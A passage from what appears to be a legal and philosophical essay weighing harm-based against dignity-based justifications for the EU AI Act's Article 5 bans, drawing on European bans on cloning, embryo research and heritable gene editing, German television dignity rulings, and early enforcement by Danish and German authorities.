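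The European Commission accepts much of this argument. Lenders may score customers on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, as long as they comply with consumer credit law, which forbids them to use data from social networks. Companies may use customers' past transactions and other relevant data to check for fraud. An insurer may charge a driver more if a device in the car shows that he speeds. An online shop may offer quicker refunds to customers who rarely return things, if everyone else can still use the normal process.

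The Act also classes AI credit scoring as high-risk, and the Commission expects the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to help keep the scoring lawful. But the EU has postponed those duties, so for now lenders have to rely on other laws for most of the detailed rules.

The legal scholar di Carpegna Brivio (2026) gives the broadest dignity-based reply in *Human Dignity and Quantified Self*. On this account, algorithms treat people as members of a statistical class and select opportunities to suit that class, which pushes everyone towards what is normal for it. The result resembles a feudal order in which people's category determines what they can become. Di Carpegna Brivio also holds that dignity cannot be balanced against anything else. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out ordinary credit scores and most insurance along with social scoring, which is much more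 than Article 5(1)(c) prohibits.

A narrower reply is more convincing. It concerns whether a score is based on what the person has done and whether she can challenge it. A borrower's missed payments are her own, and she can point out a mistake in the record, but she can do very little about neighbours who don't pay their debts. The German scoring law in OQ's case partly reflected this distinction by barring companies from using scores calculated only from address data.

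On this narrower view, the lender owes the five good borrowers an explanation and a chance to have a person reconsider their applications. That would make the refusals easier to accept, but it wouldn't prevent all of them. The dignity theorist has to concede that a lender may sometimes refuse an honest person a loan because of how strangers behaved.

### A perfectly accurate score

Many objections to scoring are objections to its mistakes. Suppose a city scored welfare recipients for fraud by analysing their friendships, purchases, movements and private messages, and the score identified every cheat and nobody else. Inspectors would never visit honest recipients, and the city would spend the money it saved on higher benefits.

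A harm theorist could still object to the surveillance. If people avoid unusual behaviour because the state might record it, as the German judges argued in 1983, they will be even more careful around a system that records everything. This is a serious harm, but the harm theorist has to weigh it against the higher benefits and the end of pointless inspections. Large enough gains would justify the score on this view.

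For a dignity theorist, perfect accuracy removes one complaint, since the city no longer suspects anyone because of what other people did. But the objection from 1969 remains, because the city has to catalogue nearly everything about a person to produce the score, and may have to catalogue even more to improve it. On this view the score is wrong however well it works. A perfectly accurate speed monitor in a car is different, because it records only how someone drives.

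The dignity theorist would also object if the score identified people who were going to cheat next year, because they haven't done anything yet and could still change their minds. The European Commission gives a similar reason for the separate ban on predicting crimes solely from profiling or personality, namely that people should answer for their actual behaviour.

Article 5(1)(c) would probably prohibit the city's score, because private messages and friendships come from contexts unrelated to welfare. The city could reply that data which identifies fraud without error is obviously connected with fraud. If courts accepted this, the context test would protect people less as systems became more capable. Courts would do better to consider where the data came from than what it can predict.

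Even if the city won that argument, the proportionality test would limit how it could use accurate scores. For example, a completely accurate record of someone's overdue library books would not justify taking away her housing benefit.

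## What happened to dignity-based bans in bioethics

If even a perfectly accurate score violates dignity, a ban on scoring should stay justified however good the technology gets. In the 1990s, European governments banned several human reproductive techniques on dignity grounds, some before anyone could carry them out. Enough time has passed to judge whether those bans stayed justified as the technology improved.

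### The laws and treaties

Germany's parliament passed the Embryo Protection Act in December 1990. *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V* (2011), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, lists the Act's main offences: fertilising an egg for any purpose except to make the woman it came from pregnant, selling an embryo, and using an embryo for any purpose except to preserve it. Under the Act, a fertilised egg that can develop counts as an embryo from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. The Act also punishes cloning and deliberate changes to the germline, the cells whose genes pass to later generations.

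The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, followed in 1997 with the *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity*, known as the Oviedo Convention. It forbids creating embryos for research, making money from the human body as such, and choosing a child's sex except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex. Article 13 allows doctors to alter a person's genes for medical reasons, but not with the aim of changing the genes of that person's descendants.

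Some of these rules apply even when the person affected consents. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), an employer may not have a job applicant's genes tested for future diseases, even with the applicant's consent, unless the test serves the applicant's own health. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work likewise makes no exception for workers who consent.

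In January 1998, less than a year after Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, 19 countries signed a treaty against human cloning, as Laurance reported in *The Independent*. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) bans any attempt to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead, and allows no exceptions. Its preamble contains both kinds of justification. It describes the deliberate creation of genetically identical people as an "instrumentalisation" contrary to dignity, and it mentions serious medical, psychological and social difficulties for everyone involved. An authority enforcing the ban would not have to prove harm or a violation of dignity, only that the doctor was trying to create such a person.

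The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, repeats several of these rules in Article 3, under the heading "Dignity". It prohibits reproductive cloning, financial gain from the human body, and eugenic practices, especially those aimed at selecting people.

### How states agreed without settling whose dignity was at stake

Cloning might violate the dignity of the embryo, of the child who grows from it, or of humanity as a whole. European governments disagreed deeply about the embryo's dignity, so they avoided the question. The Oviedo Convention protects the dignity of "all human beings" and gives rights to "everyone", but defines neither term. The Council of Europe explains that member states couldn't agree on who counts as "everyone" and left the definition to national law. It adds that they accepted that dignity deserves respect "as soon as life began", but they didn't say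 when life begins, so this didn't commit them to a position on the embryo.

The cloning protocol also leaves the meaning of "human being" to national law, and the Netherlands declared that it would apply the term only to people who had been born. A Dutch official and a Catholic bishop could therefore support the same ban for different reasons. Cass Sunstein calls this sort of compromise an incompletely theorised agreement. It worked because the banned act was concrete, and a laboratory can check whether two people share the same nuclear genes without anyone having to agree on why that matters.

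Some governments didn't accept the compromise. Germany, Belgium and Poland abstained when the Council of Europe adopted the Oviedo Convention. Many Germans thought its protections for embryos and for patients unable to consent were too weak. Britain didn't sign the Convention either, and British law allowed scientists to create embryos for research, which the Convention forbids.

The United Nations tried something similar, but its members could not agree on a treaty. They agreed that nobody should clone a baby but disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never implant it. After three years of negotiations, they voted on a non-binding declaration instead. It called on states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life.

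The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records a committee vote of 71 to 35 for the declaration, with 43 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) records its adoption in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Germany's delegate had supported it in committee but remarked that fewer than half of the UN's members had done so.

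Both sides appealed to dignity. The American delegate said that no one should produce a human life in order to destroy it for someone else's benefit, which is the object formula applied to an embryo. China and Japan wanted to keep therapeutic cloning legal and promised to respect human dignity. South Korea's delegate objected that "human life" means different things in different cultures, and Britain's delegate said that the declaration would change nothing in Britain.

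The Council of Europe had defined the cloning it banned without referring to dignity. The UN declaration called for a ban only on human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity, so a government that saw nothing undignified in therapeutic cloning could conclude that the declaration didn't cover that practice.

### Cloning, where safety and dignity agreed

Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human being, but this is weak evidence that the ban works, because few people want to clone themselves and cloning is difficult, even in animals. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and in 2018 Chinese scientists needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy monkeys. Anyone worried about miscarriages and sick children would also have reason to ban human cloning without appealing to dignity.

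The harm view struggles to explain how cloning could wrong the cloned child. Suppose a cloned girl has a weak heart but a life worth living. She can't complain that cloning left her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A harm theorist can still object to what the surrogate mothers go through, or argue that doctors should prefer methods that produce healthier children. A dignity theorist can object more directly that someone chose to give the girl another person's genes.

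The dignity argument also has a gap. Identical twins share their genes and nobody thinks less of them, so the wrong in cloning must lie in deliberately copying someone's genes. But an infertile couple might clone one partner to have a child, and love her for her own sake. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) says that someone might imagine a case of cloning that seems free of instrumentalisation, but that this would not be enough to justify the practice.

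That refusal would make the ban outlast improvements in safety, but it also extends the ban to cases that may not involve the wrong it targets. In effect, the Council of Europe presumes instrumentalisation whatever the evidence, just as a harm theorist might presume injury.

### Patents on embryos

In 1997 the German scientist Oliver Brüstle filed for a patent on immature nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells, which he hoped would help treat diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace challenged the patent. An EU directive of 1998 rules out patents on the use of human embryos "for industrial or commercial purposes", but it doesn't define "embryo", so the German judges asked the Court of Justice what the word meant.

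The Court of Justice of the European Union said it did not intend to answer medical or ethical questions. It reasoned that the legislature had wanted to exclude patents wherever they could affect respect for human dignity, and that "embryo" must therefore have a wide meaning. The court counted every fertilised human egg as an embryo, as well as parthenotes, which are unfertilised eggs that scientists have stimulated to divide. It also ruled out patents on any invention that depended on destroying embryos, however long ago, because otherwise a skilful lawyer could avoid the ban by leaving the embryos out of the application.

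Unlike the Council of Europe, the Court needed one definition for all countries. If each had its own, inventors would seek patents wherever the definition was narrowest, which would distort the common market. *Embryo and its rights*, a scholarly article on the case, objects that the Court keeps "oscillating" between arguments about the market and arguments about morality.

A British laboratory could still destroy embryos to make nerve cells, since the directive doesn't regulate research, but it couldn't patent the method. If destroying an embryo treats a human being as a mere means, refusing a patent is a weak response. The best defence of the refusal is that a patent is a privilege the state grants, and a state can decline to reward something that it lacks the power or the votes to forbid. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Brüstle keep a narrower patent, which excluded cells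 obtained by destroying embryos.

The Court of Justice had assumed, based on written submissions, that a parthenote could begin to develop into a human being as a fertilised egg can. According to Nature's *European court clears way for stem cell patents*, the stem-cell scientist Robin Lovell-Badge said that researchers had long known that parthenotes can't develop very far after implantation. International Stem Cell Corporation, an American company, wanted British patents on corneal tissue made from parthenotes, and a British court referred the question back to the Court of Justice.

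The Court of Justice of the European Union announced the correction in *An organism which is incapable of developing into a human being* (2014). An unfertilised egg counts as an embryo only if it has the "inherent capacity" to develop into a human being, and national judges must decide whether it does on well-tested scientific evidence. Minssen and Nordberg explain that this allows patents on cells from parthenotes (unfertilised eggs stimulated to divide), unless someone has genetically modified the parthenotes to make them capable of developing into a human being.

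The Court corrected a factual mistake about which things are embryos, without weakening the principle that embryos deserve protection. So even a ban that rests entirely on dignity can become outdated, because judges need scientific evidence to decide what it covers.

### Germany's exception for embryo testing

In preimplantation testing, doctors fertilise several eggs, take a few cells from each embryo, and implant only embryos without a particular disease. Most German lawyers assumed that the Embryo Protection Act prohibited this. A Berlin doctor tested embryos for three couples anyway and reported himself to the authorities. In July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted him. It found that he had intended to make his patients pregnant all along, and that the cells he tested could no longer have grown into a whole human being. The judges also pointed out that banning the test would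 make little sense when a woman could later have a prenatal test and then an abortion.

A year later, parliament voted by 326 to 260 for a limited permission rather than a complete ban. Testing remains a crime in principle, but doctors may offer it to couples with a high risk of passing on a serious hereditary disease, or when a stillbirth or miscarriage is likely. The couple need counselling and the approval of an ethics committee, and only licensed centres may do the test. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court held that these committees have no discretion, and ruled in favour of a woman whose partner had a hereditary muscle disease.

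Opponents argued that selecting embryos treats them as products to keep or throw away. If an embryo has dignity in the Constitutional Court's strict sense, and discarding it violates that dignity, then no amount of parental suffering can justify an exception. Most members of parliament must have rejected one of those premises, though they didn't have to say which.

Germany's rules on stem cells had already developed in a similar way. Scientists there may not destroy embryos to obtain stem cells, but since 2002 they have been able to import cell lines for important research if the lines were created abroad before a fixed date. The date was meant to prevent German demand from leading to the destruction of more embryos. By 2008 the older lines were becoming less useful, so parliament moved the date from 1 January 2002 to 1 May 2007. Each of these changes kept the principle in law but widened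 the exceptions for people who stood to lose from the ban.

### Editing genes that children inherit

The ban on heritable genome editing is under the most pressure. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports.

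More countries have prohibited heritable editing than have relaxed their rules. Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) counted 75 countries that prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) reports that the Council of Europe re-examined Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention and kept it. At that time, 29 countries had ratified the Convention.

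In July 2026 Japan's parliament made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo in a woman or an animal. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen, according to *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026), a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting. The Star's *Genome-editing of babies to be banned in Japan under govt-proposed Bill* (2026) mentions two worries behind the law. One is that parents might use editing to enhance a child's body or intelligence, which is close to the dignity view. The other is that editing might affect children in unexpected ways, which is plainly about harm.

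American regulations also prohibit editing embryos that could become babies, but NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought this could change under the Trump administration. Several startups hope it will. Undark (2026) describes three that were considering using the technology in pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics now wants to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Another startup, Preventive, is looking for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates.

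Scientific bodies mostly want to wait. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. ISCT (2025) gives three reasons: there isn't enough evidence that it is safe, few patients need it while other therapies are improving fast, and there is no global ethical consensus. Few need it partly because doctors can test embryos. If both parents carry a single copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, about three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, and doctors can implant one of those. Editing helps only the rare couples who can't produce a healthy embryo.

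The three organisations repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), rejecting claims that the technology was ready. In June 2026, a laboratory at Columbia University reported progress with base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes base editing as often better than older methods. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) called the Columbia work exciting but still wanted a temporary moratorium.

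The moratorium and Article 13 forbid the same thing today. But if researchers could edit embryos without any unintended changes by 2035, the case for the moratorium would depend on the lack of consensus, while Article 13 would apply exactly as before.

Article 13 also depends on what doctors intend. The Council of Europe points out that the article doesn't prohibit chemotherapy or radiotherapy, although these can damage a patient's sperm or eggs. The Council's ultimate fear is that someone will design people, or whole groups of people, with required qualities. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known defence of this fear. He argued that people whose parents had designed them might be unable to see themselves as the authors of their own lives, or as the equals of those who designed them. But Habermas accepted editing to prevent extreme suffering, because we can assume the child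 would agree. Someone whose parents had spared her Huntington's disease would hardly feel that they had treated her as an object. Article 13 prohibits even this kind of editing, so it is broader than the best dignity argument for it.

A ban based on harm has a different problem, because researchers can only find out whether edited people stay healthy, and have healthy children, by creating some and following them for decades. A regulator that needs proof of harm before it acts would have to allow the experiment first. Harm theorists can avoid this by requiring proof of safety instead, as medicines regulators do, but then Origin Genomics is entitled to try to provide it.

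### Macklin, Pinker and their critics

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* titled "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that appeals to dignity are either slogans or vague restatements of something more precise, usually respect for persons, which already requires doctors to obtain consent, protect confidentiality and avoid discrimination or abuse. She thought that people who demand a right to die with dignity, for instance, mostly want control over their treatment, and that worries about medical students practising on the dead are about the wishes of the person who died or the feelings of relatives. Macklin also criticised a 2002 report on cloning by President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. The report had dignity in its title but gave no criteria for telling when someone has violated it. Without such criteria,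 she argued, medical ethics could drop the word and lose nothing.

The Council responded in 2008 with a volume of essays, *Human Dignity and Bioethics*. The psychologist Steven Pinker reviewed it in *The New Republic* under the title "The Stupidity of Dignity". He agreed with Macklin and went further, making three charges:

- *Dignity is relative.* What looks degrading in one time or place looks normal in another.
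- *People trade it away.* They submit to undignified medical examinations and airport searches because health and safety matter more to them.
- *It does damage.* Repressive governments and religious authorities have often imposed their own idea of dignity on everyone else.

Pinker also thought the Council was using dignity to obstruct research, and that even a ten-year delay could lead to the deaths of a great many sick people.

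The volume already contained an answer to the first two charges. The physician and philosopher Daniel Sulmasy distinguished the dignity that people attribute to each other from the dignity they have simply because they are human. A patient in a backless hospital gown may lose some of the first kind but none of the second, which is the kind that concerns Kant and the German courts. Pinker's examples show that people will put up with embarrassment, but it doesn't follow that a hospital may experiment on patients without their consent if the results are valuable enough.

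The third charge is harder to answer, because Sulmasy's distinction doesn't prevent officials from presenting their own taste as a requirement of intrinsic dignity. The French mayor who banned dwarf-throwing relied on dignity as constraint, even though the man he was protecting opposed the ban. But the charge doesn't apply to dignity as empowerment, which Pinker could mostly accept under the name of autonomy.

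Macklin's argument works best for adults who can decide for themselves. A harder case is a man with advanced dementia whose nurses dress him up to amuse each other. He isn't distressed, he never finds out, and he has little autonomy left to respect. Macklin could still condemn the nurses, since respect for persons includes protecting people who can't protect themselves. But then his claim to respect depends on his standing as a human being, not on his ability to choose. Most defenders of dignity mean the same thing by the word, so the dispute on this point is largely verbal.

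The Oviedo Convention also shows that dignity can lead to precise rules. It sometimes allows research on children that won't benefit them. To prevent researchers from treating a child as a mere instrument, it requires that the risk and burden be minimal, that no adult volunteers could provide the same knowledge, and that the child doesn't object. Taking a single blood sample usually meets these conditions. An ethics committee can apply them without a theory of dignity, which partly answers Macklin's demand for criteria. She could reply that the conditions would be just as good without any mention of dignity.

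Macklin is probably right that dignity adds nothing in most of medicine. It clearly adds something when no existing person's autonomy or welfare is at stake, as with embryos and children not yet conceived. But people also disagree most about whose dignity is involved in these cases.

### What carries over to AI

In 2025, thirteen scholars applied Macklin's complaint about the word "dignity" to AI ethics, but legislators can learn more from the history of these bans than from the dispute over the word. The cloning protocol suggests that countries can agree on a ban without agreeing on the reason for it, provided that the ban describes a concrete act. The AI Act's ban on scraping facial images does this. Its ban on manipulation is more like the UN declaration, because people who disagree about what manipulation is will still disagree about what the ban covers, although the harm threshold narrows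 that disagreement.

The bans also came under pressure when people had a strong interest in an exception. Couples who feared passing on a fatal disease persuaded the German parliament to allow embryo testing, while hardly anyone lobbied for cloning. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition already exempts medical and safety uses, and it will probably face demands for more exceptions if the software becomes good at tasks such as noticing that an employee is suicidal. If the legislature wants the ban to survive those demands, it should explain now whether it objects to the software's errors or to employers reading their employees' feelings at all.

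The analogy with embryos is limited because users of AI systems, unlike embryos, can consent, complain and report what happened to them. Lawmakers had to decide on the embryo's behalf, and dignity gave some of them a reason to protect it. There is less need for a dignity that overrides the choices of people who can speak for themselves. Regulators can also study millions of chatbot users, whereas in 1998 there were no cloned people to study. Mistakes are easier to undo as well, since a company can withdraw a chatbot quickly, while an edited gene may pass to later generations. These differences weaken the case for banning AI practices before anyone has shown that they do harm.

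The contrast is less sharp for hidden practices. The hotel guest could have complained in principle, but she never learned that the chain had deceived her, so in practice she was no better placed than someone who can't speak. The same goes for a welfare recipient who doesn't know that inspectors visited her because of a score. The law can require companies and agencies to tell these people, which it can't do for an embryo. If a practice works only as long as people don't know about it, a duty to disclose it would have much the same effect as a ban.

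## Which kind of rule can be enforced

Neither a ban nor a duty to disclose protects anyone unless an authority can prove that a company has broken it. This is what an authority must establish under three of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act:

| | Manipulation, point (a) | Social scoring, point (c) | Intimate images, point (ba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | An AI system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | An AI system rates or classifies people over time by their behaviour or characteristics | An AI system generates or alters a realistic intimate depiction of an identifiable person |
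| Intent or effect | The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment | Provider: such images are the system's purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards. Deployer: uses the system to make them |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None, but the treatment must be out of context, unjustified or disproportionate | None |
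| Causation | From the technique to the decision, and from the decision to the harm | From the score to the treatment | From the system to the image |
| Consent | Not an element | Not an element | The person did not explicitly consent to this image |
| Hardest to prove | Causation | That the treatment was out of context or unjustified | That the safeguards were inadequate |

The manipulation ban requires the most proof, much of it about what a person was thinking. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025), guidance from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), divides the ban into six conditions, all of which must be met for it to apply. The enforcing authority doesn't have to show intent, but it must be able to prove that the person would probably have decided differently without the system's influence. The agency considers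 the person's usual decisions and preferences, how intensively the system interacted with the person, and whether anything else influenced the decision.

### Proving what caused a decision

Suppose the hotel chain sends its false message to 10,000 customers and an honest one to 10,000 similar customers. In the first group 600 people book the emptier hotel, and in the second 400 do. If the false message put nobody off, it changed about 200 decisions. But 400 of the 600 would have booked that hotel anyway, so for any one of them the message probably made no difference, and an authority that had to prove its case separately for each customer would lose every time.

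Article 5 refers to "a person or a group of persons", so statistical evidence about the whole group should be enough. The Danish guidance also mentions groups, but its examples of a changed decision are about individuals who do something drastic or act against their religious or political convictions. Those examples don't resemble an ordinary decision like booking a hotel room, which isn't out of character for anyone.

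The authority also needs the numbers. The chain may have run a comparison like this, as online businesses often do, but it has no reason to volunteer the results. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and an ordinary booking assistant isn't one. The 2024 draft of Denmark's implementing law, published by the Danish parliament, provided for technical examinations and for help from independent experts and, if necessary, the police, but these powers are useful only if the company has kept relevant records.

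Likely harm is another problem because, as the Danish agency concedes, it can be difficult to prove. The agency expects a high threshold for applying the ban where nobody can show actual, direct harm. If so, a rule meant to prevent harm will mostly be enforceable after the harm has happened.

The agency counts small losses as significant harm more readily than the European Commission seems to. One of its examples is many people losing small sums, enough to be inconvenient in everyday life. On that reading, the AI shopping assistant that cost 40,000 people €50 each would meet the harm threshold. The Commission's remark that effects should be significant "in each case" suggests it wouldn't. *Significant Harm in EU Law*, an analysis of voice assistants, points out that because the term is undefined, whoever interprets it has more discretion and companies are less certain of the law. Critics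 usually make this complaint about dignity, but here it applies to the main element of a harm rule.

The agency's fictional example of a banned practice avoids nearly all these difficulties. In it, a chatbot poses as a teenager and texts more than 100 parents, claiming to have received a penalty charge that they must pay immediately. The messages are in writing, the payments appear on bank statements, and no parent would knowingly pay a stranger's penalty. So the ban is easiest to enforce against conduct that is already fraud.

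### Rules that need less proof

Under the social scoring ban, an authority has less to prove about anyone's state of mind. The score and the decision based on it are usually on record. The parties may still dispute whether the data came from an unrelated context and whether the treatment was justified. Both are matters of judgement, so a company might disclose everything and still not know whether it had broken the law.

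Simplified guidance can make this worse. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's one-page leaflet, *Forbudt brug af AI*, describes the scoring ban as covering ratings that lead to "harmful treatment" (in Danish, *skadelig behandling*), but under the law, unfavourable treatment is enough. An official who relied on the leaflet might look for harm that the law doesn't require and close the case of a woman whose only loss was an afternoon spent on a fraud inspection.

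In an intimate-image case, the image itself is evidence, and the person in it can say whether she agreed. Nobody has to work out how she would otherwise have behaved or prove that she suffered. The hardest part is deciding whether a provider's safeguards matched the state of the art, which takes technical experts, but they can examine the system as it is now.

The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is simpler still. Another leaflet, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, explains that the ban covers software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, in either setting. An inspector can check what the software does and where it is used from a contract and a demonstration. The leaflet adds that tiredness and pain are physical states, not emotions. This gives vendors a reason to sell boredom detection as tiredness detection, but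 an inspector can test for that too.

### How German regulators enforce dignity on television

For about two decades, Germany has enforced a rule against television broadcasts that violate human dignity. The rule is part of a treaty between the German states on the protection of minors in the media. Its main example of a violation is showing real people who are dying or in serious physical or mental suffering, without a legitimate interest in presenting the events that way. The consent of the people shown makes no difference. A joint commission of the regional media authorities (the KJM) assesses the programme, the responsible authority acts on the commission's decision, and the broadcaster can go to court.

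In December 2004 the channel RTL showed footage of a nurse mistreating and insulting a helpless 91-year-old man, and it used similar reports in several news and magazine programmes the same day. The Hanover Administrative Court upheld the media authority's finding against RTL, and an appeal court in Lüneburg confirmed it in October 2008 (Ridinger, 2009, *Lüneburg Court Confirms that RTL Programme Breached Human Dignity*). The judges saw no legitimate reason to show the man's suffering in such detail, though RTL may have wanted to expose problems in the care system. The Hanover court had rejected two challenges by RTL on a single day in February 2007 (Lamprecht-Weißenborn, 2007, *Court Upholds Rulings that TV Programmes Breached Human Dignity and Youth Protection Provisions*).

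The best-known case concerned "Die Super Nanny", an RTL series about a childcare expert who helped struggling families. In a 2011 episode, a single mother shouted at, threatened and hit her children. RTL showed several of these scenes repeatedly, in the episode and in trailers. The nanny persuaded the mother to stop and to attend therapy. After many viewers complained, the KJM decided unanimously that the broadcast violated human dignity, and Lower Saxony's media authority formally reprimanded RTL.

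The Hanover court upheld the reprimand in July 2014. According to Bachmeier (2014), in *Hanover Administrative Court rules that 2011 Episode of “Die Super Nanny” breached human dignity*, the court accepted that the programme was obviously meant to improve the family's situation but held that this could not justify violating the children's dignity. The court thus applied the absolute German doctrine to a private company. It allowed RTL to appeal because the case was of fundamental importance.

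RTL had also argued that the television industry's self-regulatory body had cleared the episode for broadcast after 8 p.m. Such clearance normally gives a broadcaster some protection, but the court held that it could not prevent a reprimand where dignity was at stake. So a company could get approval in advance and still break the rule. RTL did have some warning, though, because Muradian (2006) had discussed the series in light of the Basic Law's dignity guarantee at a public event in Lower Saxony five years before the episode.

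In October 2023 the Schleswig-Holstein Administrative Court overturned a media authority's decision that a television programme had violated human dignity (Etteldorf, 2023, *Administrative Court overturns media authority decision on TV programme's human dignity violation*). The channel Sat.1 had broadcast a documentary series about paramedics, including a sequence of about 15 minutes in which they treated a man who had suffered a seizure in a supermarket. The sequence showed his bloody, unblurred face and foam around his mouth. The media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein objected that Sat.1 had repeated the close-ups, added music and cut to other stories to build tension. The court considered the programme's overall character and found it a mainly realistic portrayal of paramedics' work. The ruling was still open to appeal.

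These decisions are hard to reconcile. The reports on elder abuse and the "Super Nanny" episode broke the rule despite their worthwhile purpose, yet the paramedic series was allowed because of its overall character. The rule covers suffering from any cause, so it shouldn't matter that the earlier programmes showed people being cruel while this one showed people helping. The man on the supermarket floor was as helpless as the 91-year-old, and a careful producer who had read the earlier judgments would probably have blurred his face.

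The regulators nevertheless assess dignity by checking how long a scene lasts, how often it recurs, and whether the repetition still tells viewers anything. In another case against RTL, about a girl's suffering, the Lower Saxony authority (NLM) reported the KJM's view that the repeated footage no longer illustrated the facts and had made the victim an object for illustrating a social problem, in order to stir viewers' emotions. This reasoning applies the object formula, but the evidence was a recording that anyone could watch. The authority did not have to prove in any of these cases that the broadcast had injured anybody.

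Such findings seem to be rare. The KJM investigated only six broadcasting cases of any kind between March 2023 and February 2025, down from 26 in the previous two years, according to heise online's *Protection of minors in media sees dramatic rise in complaints and checks*. Dignity cases are also slow. The dispute over the nurse lasted almost four years from broadcast to appeal judgment, and the one over the paramedics took nearly three years to reach a first judgment.

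The harm rule in the same treaty has also failed in court. The ProSieben programme "Galileo" showed and explained what happens when someone holds their tongue against an icy metal bar. The KJM thought this could harm children's development, but the broadcaster won on appeal in Berlin, according to its law firm, DLA Piper (2022). These cases are too few to show which kind of rule survives more often in court, but judges have overturned decisions based on both.

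Copying the German dignity rule into AI law would be risky for two reasons. First, every viewer sees the same broadcast, whereas a chatbot gives each user a different conversation, which the company may delete. Second, RTL received a reprimand for the "Super Nanny" episode, and a company can tolerate some uncertainty about reprimands, but it has a stronger claim to know in advance what the law forbids when the penalty could be 7 per cent of its turnover.

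### What authorities have done under Article 5

The maximum fine for breaking any Article 5 ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so the penalty for social scoring by a welfare agency can vary by country.

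When setting a fine, authorities must consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. So harm and intent can affect the penalty even under a ban that doesn't require proof of either. The advertising agency that made a nude video of a singer for a pitch and then deleted it would have broken the law but should pay a far smaller fine than a website that sold thousands of such videos.

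Denmark was the first EU member state to pass a law implementing the AI Act, in May 2025, as PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* reports. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025), the Agency for Digital Government enforces the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, while the data protection authority enforces those on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. The ban on live facial recognition by police doesn't apply in Denmark because of its opt-out from EU justice policy.

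Authorities have been able to impose sanctions since 2 August 2025. That October, the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen described practical experience as very limited. In September 2026, it announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices. Telemarketing was among the sectors it inspected, a sensible place to start because telemarketers have an obvious motive to pressure people and to analyse their voices for signs of emotion.

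Germany was slower. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the federal government didn't publish its draft implementing law until September. The draft gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, which already advised companies on the bans.

The European Commission has concentrated on other parts of the AI Act. Its first reported use of its new enforcement powers was to ask some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents, som EU i al hemmelighed er ved* (2026), in the Danish edition of Computerworld, still described the Act's first major test as yet to come and identified two incidents that might provide it. By early December 2026, no fine, order or reference to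 the Court of Justice under Article 5 appears to have become public.

This silence is weak evidence that the bans are unenforceable. Sanctions have been available for only 16 months, the ban on intimate images began to apply on 2 December, and the German television cases took years. Some companies may also have dropped a practice when they learned it was illegal. But authorities may rarely choose Article 5, because they have other laws that require less proof or that experienced staff already enforce. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission had already used other digital laws to scrutinise generative AI. In January 2026, for example, it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into X, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people.

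### Texas and proof of intent

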